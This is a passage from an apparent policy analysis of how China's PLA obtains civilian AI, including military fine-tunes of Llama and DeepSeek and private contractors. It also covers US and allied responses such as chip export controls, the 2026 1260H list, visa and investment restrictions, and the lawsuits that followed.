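One project could account for several of the 9,000 requests, because they include early announcements of an intention to buy as well as formal tenders. The 2,857 awards therefore don't imply that two-thirds of the projects failed. Probasco and colleagues do not know which requests led to working systems. Outsiders also have trouble checking their reading of the documents, because these are no longer online and the study does not cite them.

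### Llama, DeepSeek and AI without a seller

Military researchers obtain some of the most capable civilian AI without a contract, because developers such as Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China publish models that anyone can download and adapt.

The best-known military adaptation is ChatBIT, which six Chinese researchers described in a 2024 paper. Two came from bodies under the AMS, and others from Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. They took an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and trained it further on military dialogue, so that it could answer questions and help analyse open-source intelligence. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that the team used only 100,000 dialogue records. Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company called any use by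 the PLA unauthorised, but it has few ways to stop someone who has already downloaded the model.

The researchers' tests were also modest. According to Sunny Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another Llama-based model, on BLEU and ROUGE. These standard measures compare a model's wording with a reference text, so a high score does not show that an officer could rely on the answer. News reports also mentioned a figure of 90 percent of GPT-4's ability, but that claim was about Vicuna. The ChatBIT paper does not specify whether anyone put the system into service.

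State-owned companies have also experimented with Llama. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to help choose methods of jamming enemy radar, and reported that their system's score improved by about 25 to 31 percent in a simulation. In such cases the military supplier is a state-owned company, but a foreign commercial laboratory did much of the underlying work, and a count of private contractors could miss all of it.

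DeepSeek has since become the more important source. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) reports dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters (2025) saw a dozen such tenders, and only one that mentioned Qwen, the rival model from Alibaba. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) reports a later review that also found requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translating, writing documents and analyzing flight paths, and another wanted it in a training system for cyberattacks.

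Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that the Jamestown Foundation found. They build tools around the model and supply the computers to run it. One of the largest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells machines based on Huawei chips. The tenders are therefore good evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek's technology, but do not show that DeepSeek itself works for the PLA. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions.

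Military researchers still use American hardware. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, compared with 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Some of the Nvidia chips may have reached China before the United States restricted their export in 2022.

The clearest reports of DeepSeek in use come from outside combat. Wang notes that PLA hospitals have adopted it for administration, and a senior AVIC aircraft designer has said that his team uses it in research. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. The unveiling is not evidence that the PLA bought the vehicle, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products it had read about existed.

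Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and speed alone is little evidence of the assessments' quality. PLA specialists at the army's artillery and air defence academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small unmanned vehicles, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Other Chinese evaluations reported tests on too few examples and unstable advice, including over-aggressive choices of target.

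### What still keeps private companies out

The PLA has made small projects fairly accessible, but many of its procurement requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years. This excludes the newest companies, which in AI may be the most inventive. Their technology can still reach the PLA through open models. For example, DeepSeek was founded in 2023, but an older company can bid for a contract and build its product on DeepSeek's model.

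Secrecy is a harder barrier, because a company that is not eligible for classified work cannot easily see or store military data. Wang questions whether models trained on such a narrow supply of data would be reliable. Shanxi 100 Trust is eligible, which is partly why it can compete with state-owned companies. Even eligible companies still face the data shortage that PLA authors complain of, which, according to The Decoder, extends to the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons.

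Major weapons contracts remain largely closed to private companies. The PLA has traditionally given them to state-owned companies without open competition, which is why Tengden's drone is unusual. Even when private and state-owned companies work together, Wang expects friction between start-ups that learn by trial and error and large arms groups that protect their own departments. This expectation is reasonable, but Wang cites no projects that failed for this reason.

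Many companies still find the business attractive. An average contract of $170,048 will not support a large research team, but McFaul and colleagues point out that a first public contract can lead to others that the PLA awards by invitation, often at better margins than civilian sales. Registered suppliers can also receive subsidies. The PLA can also exclude suppliers. In 2024 it barred Huaru Technology, a simulation company on the command and control institute's council, from military procurement for three years for breaking the bidding rules.

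## How have the United States and other governments responded, and is the response well founded?

Since 2020 the United States has cited military-civil fusion to justify restrictions on exports, visas, investment and government contracts. Some of these restrictions apply to the whole of China and others to named organisations. The restrictions have a real basis, because civilian companies and universities supply the PLA. But most of the newer suppliers are not under US sanctions, and several measures penalise people and companies for an affiliation rather than for anything they have done for the PLA.

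### Exports, visas and investment

The Commerce Department widened its military end-user rule for China on 28 April 2020. Exporters of certain goods already needed a licence if they knew the goods would have a military use. The change also required one if the buyer was a "military end user", even if the order was for civilian purposes. The term covers armed forces and any organisation whose work is intended to support military uses, so it can include private companies. The department told exporters to check Chinese customers more carefully because of China's "widespread civil-military integration".

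A month later President Trump signed Proclamation 10043. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have ever studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. Undergraduates are exempt. The proclamation defines fusion as Chinese efforts "to acquire and divert foreign technologies" for military use, although the Chinese strategy mostly draws on China's own civilian economy. The US government has not published the list of organisations, so applicants cannot check whether their university is on it. CSET researchers estimated in 2021 that the rule would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. President Biden left it in force.

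The United States then restricted investment. In November 2020 Trump barred Americans from buying shares in listed "Communist Chinese military companies", asserting in his order that China enlarged its military-industrial complex "by compelling civilian Chinese companies to support its military and intelligence activities". Biden's order of August 2023 restricted new American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. It described countries that remove the barriers between their civilian and military sectors, but did not name fusion. Under the Treasury's rules, in force since 2 January 2025, Americans may not invest in a Chinese developer of AI for military use, or in a Chinese developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, whoever its customers are. Congress wrote a version of these limits into law in December 2025.

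The Entity List targets individual companies. When the Commerce Department added SenseTime and iFlytek in 2019, it cited repression in Xinjiang. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, a large language model developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, and several Zhipu subsidiaries, saying they advanced China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The notice did not identify a military contract or product, and Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

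### Chips

The chip controls of 7 October 2022 apply to every buyer in China. At first a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections, and a year later the Commerce Department closed that loophole by dropping the second limit. The department had justified the original rule by citing military-civil fusion and arguing that advanced computing would help the PLA make faster and more accurate decisions and improve its autonomous systems. Restricting sales to the whole country makes sense if officials cannot reliably tell civilian buyers from military ones.

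In January 2026 the Trump administration partly abandoned that approach and began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200. The buyer must screen its customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that sales to China may not exceed half of those in the United States, that the US government takes up to 25 percent of the revenue, and that buyers may not use the chips for military purposes. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a congressional hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

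The department then approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. The records, which a House committee released on 19 November 2026, include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers joined the list only after their licences had cleared. The two departments therefore worked from opposite assumptions about the same companies. The licences are hard to defend unless Alibaba's customer screening is good enough to keep the chips from the PLA, in which case its links to the state matter less than the list implies.

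Far fewer chips have reached China than the licences allow. In July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then China was also restricting imports. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter and has since stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, 2026).

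Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to national security but mentions neither fusion nor the PLA. The controls now limit Chinese AI in general, and military use is one reason among several.

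In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, so that a listed group could no longer buy through an unlisted subsidiary. Washington had justified this "Affiliates Rule" on national security grounds, but suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. China suspended its own export controls on 16 American organisations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

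### The June 2026 list

Congress first asked the Pentagon for a list of Chinese military companies in October 1998, in the defence act for the 1999 fiscal year. The Pentagon published no list until June 2020, when it named 20 companies (Zhou, 2025, *US adds Tencent, CATL to list of Chinese firms*). Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021 replaced the old mandate and made "military-civil fusion contributor" a separate category. To be listed, a company must also operate in the United States, directly or indirectly.

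The Pentagon announced its 2026 update to the 1260H list on 13 February, then withdrew it without an official explanation. That version left out two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, which angered some in Washington who favour a harder line on China. The final list, published on 8 June, includes both companies and has 188 entries, up from 134. Among the new entries are Alibaba, Baidu, the carmakers BYD and Nio, and the robot maker Unitree. Ten earlier entries came off, including subsidiaries of the shipping group COSCO, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*.

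In the accompanying press release, which Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* quotes, the Pentagon said that fusion gives the PLA access to technology from "companies, universities, and research programs that appear to be civilian entities". The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the grounds for each company. Those for some of the best-known names are brief:

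| Company | Stated link to the state or military | Stated reason for calling it a fusion contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Indirect affiliation with the commission that manages state-owned companies | Affiliation with the industry ministry |
| Baidu | The same | The same |
| BYD | Affiliation with the commission and the industry ministry | Affiliation with the ministry; presence in, or affiliation with, a fusion enterprise zone |
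| Unitree | Indirect ownership by, and affiliation with, the commission | State help through its "Little Giant" title |
| Tencent | Indirect affiliation with the PLA | None given |

None of these entries includes a sale to the PLA, and the notice does not specify what the affiliations consist of. The industry ministry does supervise the defence industry, but it also regulates telecommunications, software and manufacturing, so most large Chinese technology companies have dealings with it. It has given the "Little Giant" title to more than 10,000 specialised smaller companies. The Pentagon may have stronger unpublished evidence. Other entries are more specific. The drone maker JOUAV, for example, has a direct affiliation with the PLA, and the navigation company Geosun has a military production licence.

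In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the PLA with operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the accusation. PLA units have also asked for the company's Qwen models, but anyone can download many of those without dealing with Alibaba.

The main legal effect of listing is on Pentagon contracts. It does not freeze a company's assets, block exports to it or stop Americans from buying its shares. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* says that since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies or those they control. From 30 June 2027 it also may not buy their goods and services through other suppliers, which could affect batteries, memory chips and software inside American products. Cautious businesses may go further than the law requires and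 drop a listed partner altogether. Investors took the news calmly, with Alibaba's shares falling 1.43 percent the next day and Baidu's rising slightly.

The companies rejected the label. A spokesperson told the state-run *Global Times* that Alibaba was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). Baidu, BYD and the drug-services company WuXi AppTec also called their inclusion baseless. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns (Shi, *How will the Pentagon’s expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect*, 2026).

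On 22 June Beijing barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, including two rare-earth companies, and excluded the products of 46 American companies from Chinese government procurement. Most of the targets were defence contractors that sold little to China, and the procurement ban exempted goods that American-owned companies make in China. Geopolitechs describes the response as largely symbolic but sees the procurement ban, which mirrors the Pentagon's, as a warning to American companies with more to lose.

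### The lawsuits

WuXi AppTec sued on 11 June and Alibaba later the same month. Alibaba has won only on a side issue, a separate law that stops the Pentagon from working with companies whose lobbyists also represent a listed company. All of Alibaba's lobbyists dropped the company when the law took effect. A federal judge gave Alibaba a temporary reprieve in July, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026) reports that the judge ruled in October that the government could not refuse contracts because of such lobbying ties. The ruling did not remove Alibaba from the list, where it remained in late November.

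Earlier cases show how much depends on the wording of the law. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a judge to block its listing under the older mandate. The Pentagon had based the listing on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, and it soon removed the company. It also dropped AMEC, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, after a lawsuit in 2024. But under section 1260H an affiliation with the industry ministry can be enough to list a company, and courts have given the Pentagon more latitude. In September 2025 a judge rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments about the drone maker DJI but still upheld the listing, partly because DJI had a state technology award and its drones have military uses. A listing upheld in court may therefore be weak evidence of how much the company does for the PLA.

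### Universities and other governments

Australia has focused on the technology being shared. Since September 2024, Australian law has required people in Australia to have a permit to pass controlled military or dual-use technology to many foreign nationals, even within the country. The law does not mention China or military-civil fusion. It exempts fundamental research and citizens of about 25 approved countries, which do not include China. In separate guidelines, the government asks universities to examine their foreign partners, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's ratings of Chinese universities help them do so.

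Since 2024, Canada's federal research agencies have refused grants in sensitive fields, including AI, if a researcher on the project is affiliated with any of about 100 listed organisations. Most are Chinese, and they include the Seven Sons of National Defense. Unlike Proclamation 10043, the Canadian policy lets scientists check whether an institution is listed and, if necessary, end the affiliation, because the list is public and only current affiliations count.

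American universities have ended whole partnerships, mostly under pressure from Congress rather than because the law required it. Georgia Tech announced its withdrawal from a joint institute with Tianjin University in September 2024. The University of Michigan ended its nearly twenty-year-old joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University in January 2025. Shanghai Jiao Tong sells AI research to the PLA, so Michigan had reason to be careful about which laboratories it worked with. But the institute mainly taught engineering students, and closing it did not stop Shanghai Jiao Tong from bidding for military contracts.

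### An accomplished system or an aspiration?

Supporters of broad restrictions argue that under military-civil fusion any capable Chinese company or university is a possible military supplier. In their view, waiting for proof of a contract means acting too late, because the Party can put pressure on private companies, ownership is often opaque, and a company with no military customers today may win a military contract next year. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies" in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), the committee's statement on a bill to give Congress oversight of chip sales.

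Kania and Lorand Laskai (2021) made the main case against this in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a report for the think tank CNAS. They argued that Washington was mistaking a goal for a finished system. Beijing kept calling for fusion because the defence sector remained hard for outsiders to enter, and officials were still using incentives to attract private companies. A policy that treated every Chinese organisation as a participant would exaggerate the threat and give up useful cooperation. Kania does take the PLA seriously, and has documented its interest in civilian AI since 2017.

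The contract data from 2023 and 2024 make this critique partly out of date. By then, hundreds of private companies and some civilian universities were selling AI-related goods to the PLA, so their involvement was more than an aspiration, whether or not fusion policy brought them in. These companies are still a tiny share of China's technology sector. The data show that many kinds of organisation can become suppliers, but not that all of them should already count as suppliers.

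McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the private vendors and research institutions in their data were not under US sanctions. Supporters of a tougher policy can reasonably conclude that the lists are too short, but longer lists would be hard to maintain because many suppliers are small, recently founded and easy to replace. The 1260H list is also a poor guide to which companies matter most to the PLA, because a company must operate in the United States to be listed. That requirement may explain why the list includes Alibaba but not Sichuan Tengden, whose combat drones the PLA flies near Taiwan.

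Broad rules avoid that problem, but they also stop civilian research. The visa ban excludes former students of listed universities whether they studied missile guidance or crop science, unless officials decide that the field is harmless. Some of those excluded will do the same research in China instead. McFaul and colleagues therefore want restrictions based on evidence about particular organisations, with room for harmless collaboration. Bresnick expects blunter restrictions and told *The Wall Street Journal* that there was "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy", according to CSET.

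The case for the chip controls depends less on how well military-civil fusion works than the case for the other measures does. The PLA can download a model that a civilian company trained on American chips, so the company may strengthen the PLA without ever dealing with it. This argument means accepting that the controls fall mainly on civilian users, and it is weaker for the many military tasks that small or older models can do.

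### Do the controls push companies towards the state?

A company that loses foreign investors, suppliers and customers has more reason to seek them at home, where the state is a large investor and buyer. The clearest example is SenseTime, which the US Treasury put on an investment blacklist in December 2021, days before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime relaunched the sale without American buyers and relied heavily on Chinese state-backed funds. Zhipu raised money from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within about two months of joining the Entity List. But both companies already had state investors, so the restrictions probably strengthened an existing tendency. Taking state money is also different from doing military work, and neither case shows a company turning to the PLA because of sanctions.

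Most of the private vendors in the CSET data were never sanctioned, so sanctions cannot directly explain why they sell to the PLA. Hostility between the United States and China may have contributed by making foreign markets look less promising, but for many vendors, subsidies and follow-on contracts are enough to explain the decision.

The effect on chip suppliers is clearer. American limits gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic makers, and Beijing's import restrictions have since reinforced it. James reports that Chinese chips had taken over much of the home market by the time the H200 arrived. The PLA may benefit in the long run from a domestic supplier that Washington cannot cut off, but so far Chinese developers have had to work with fewer of the best chips.
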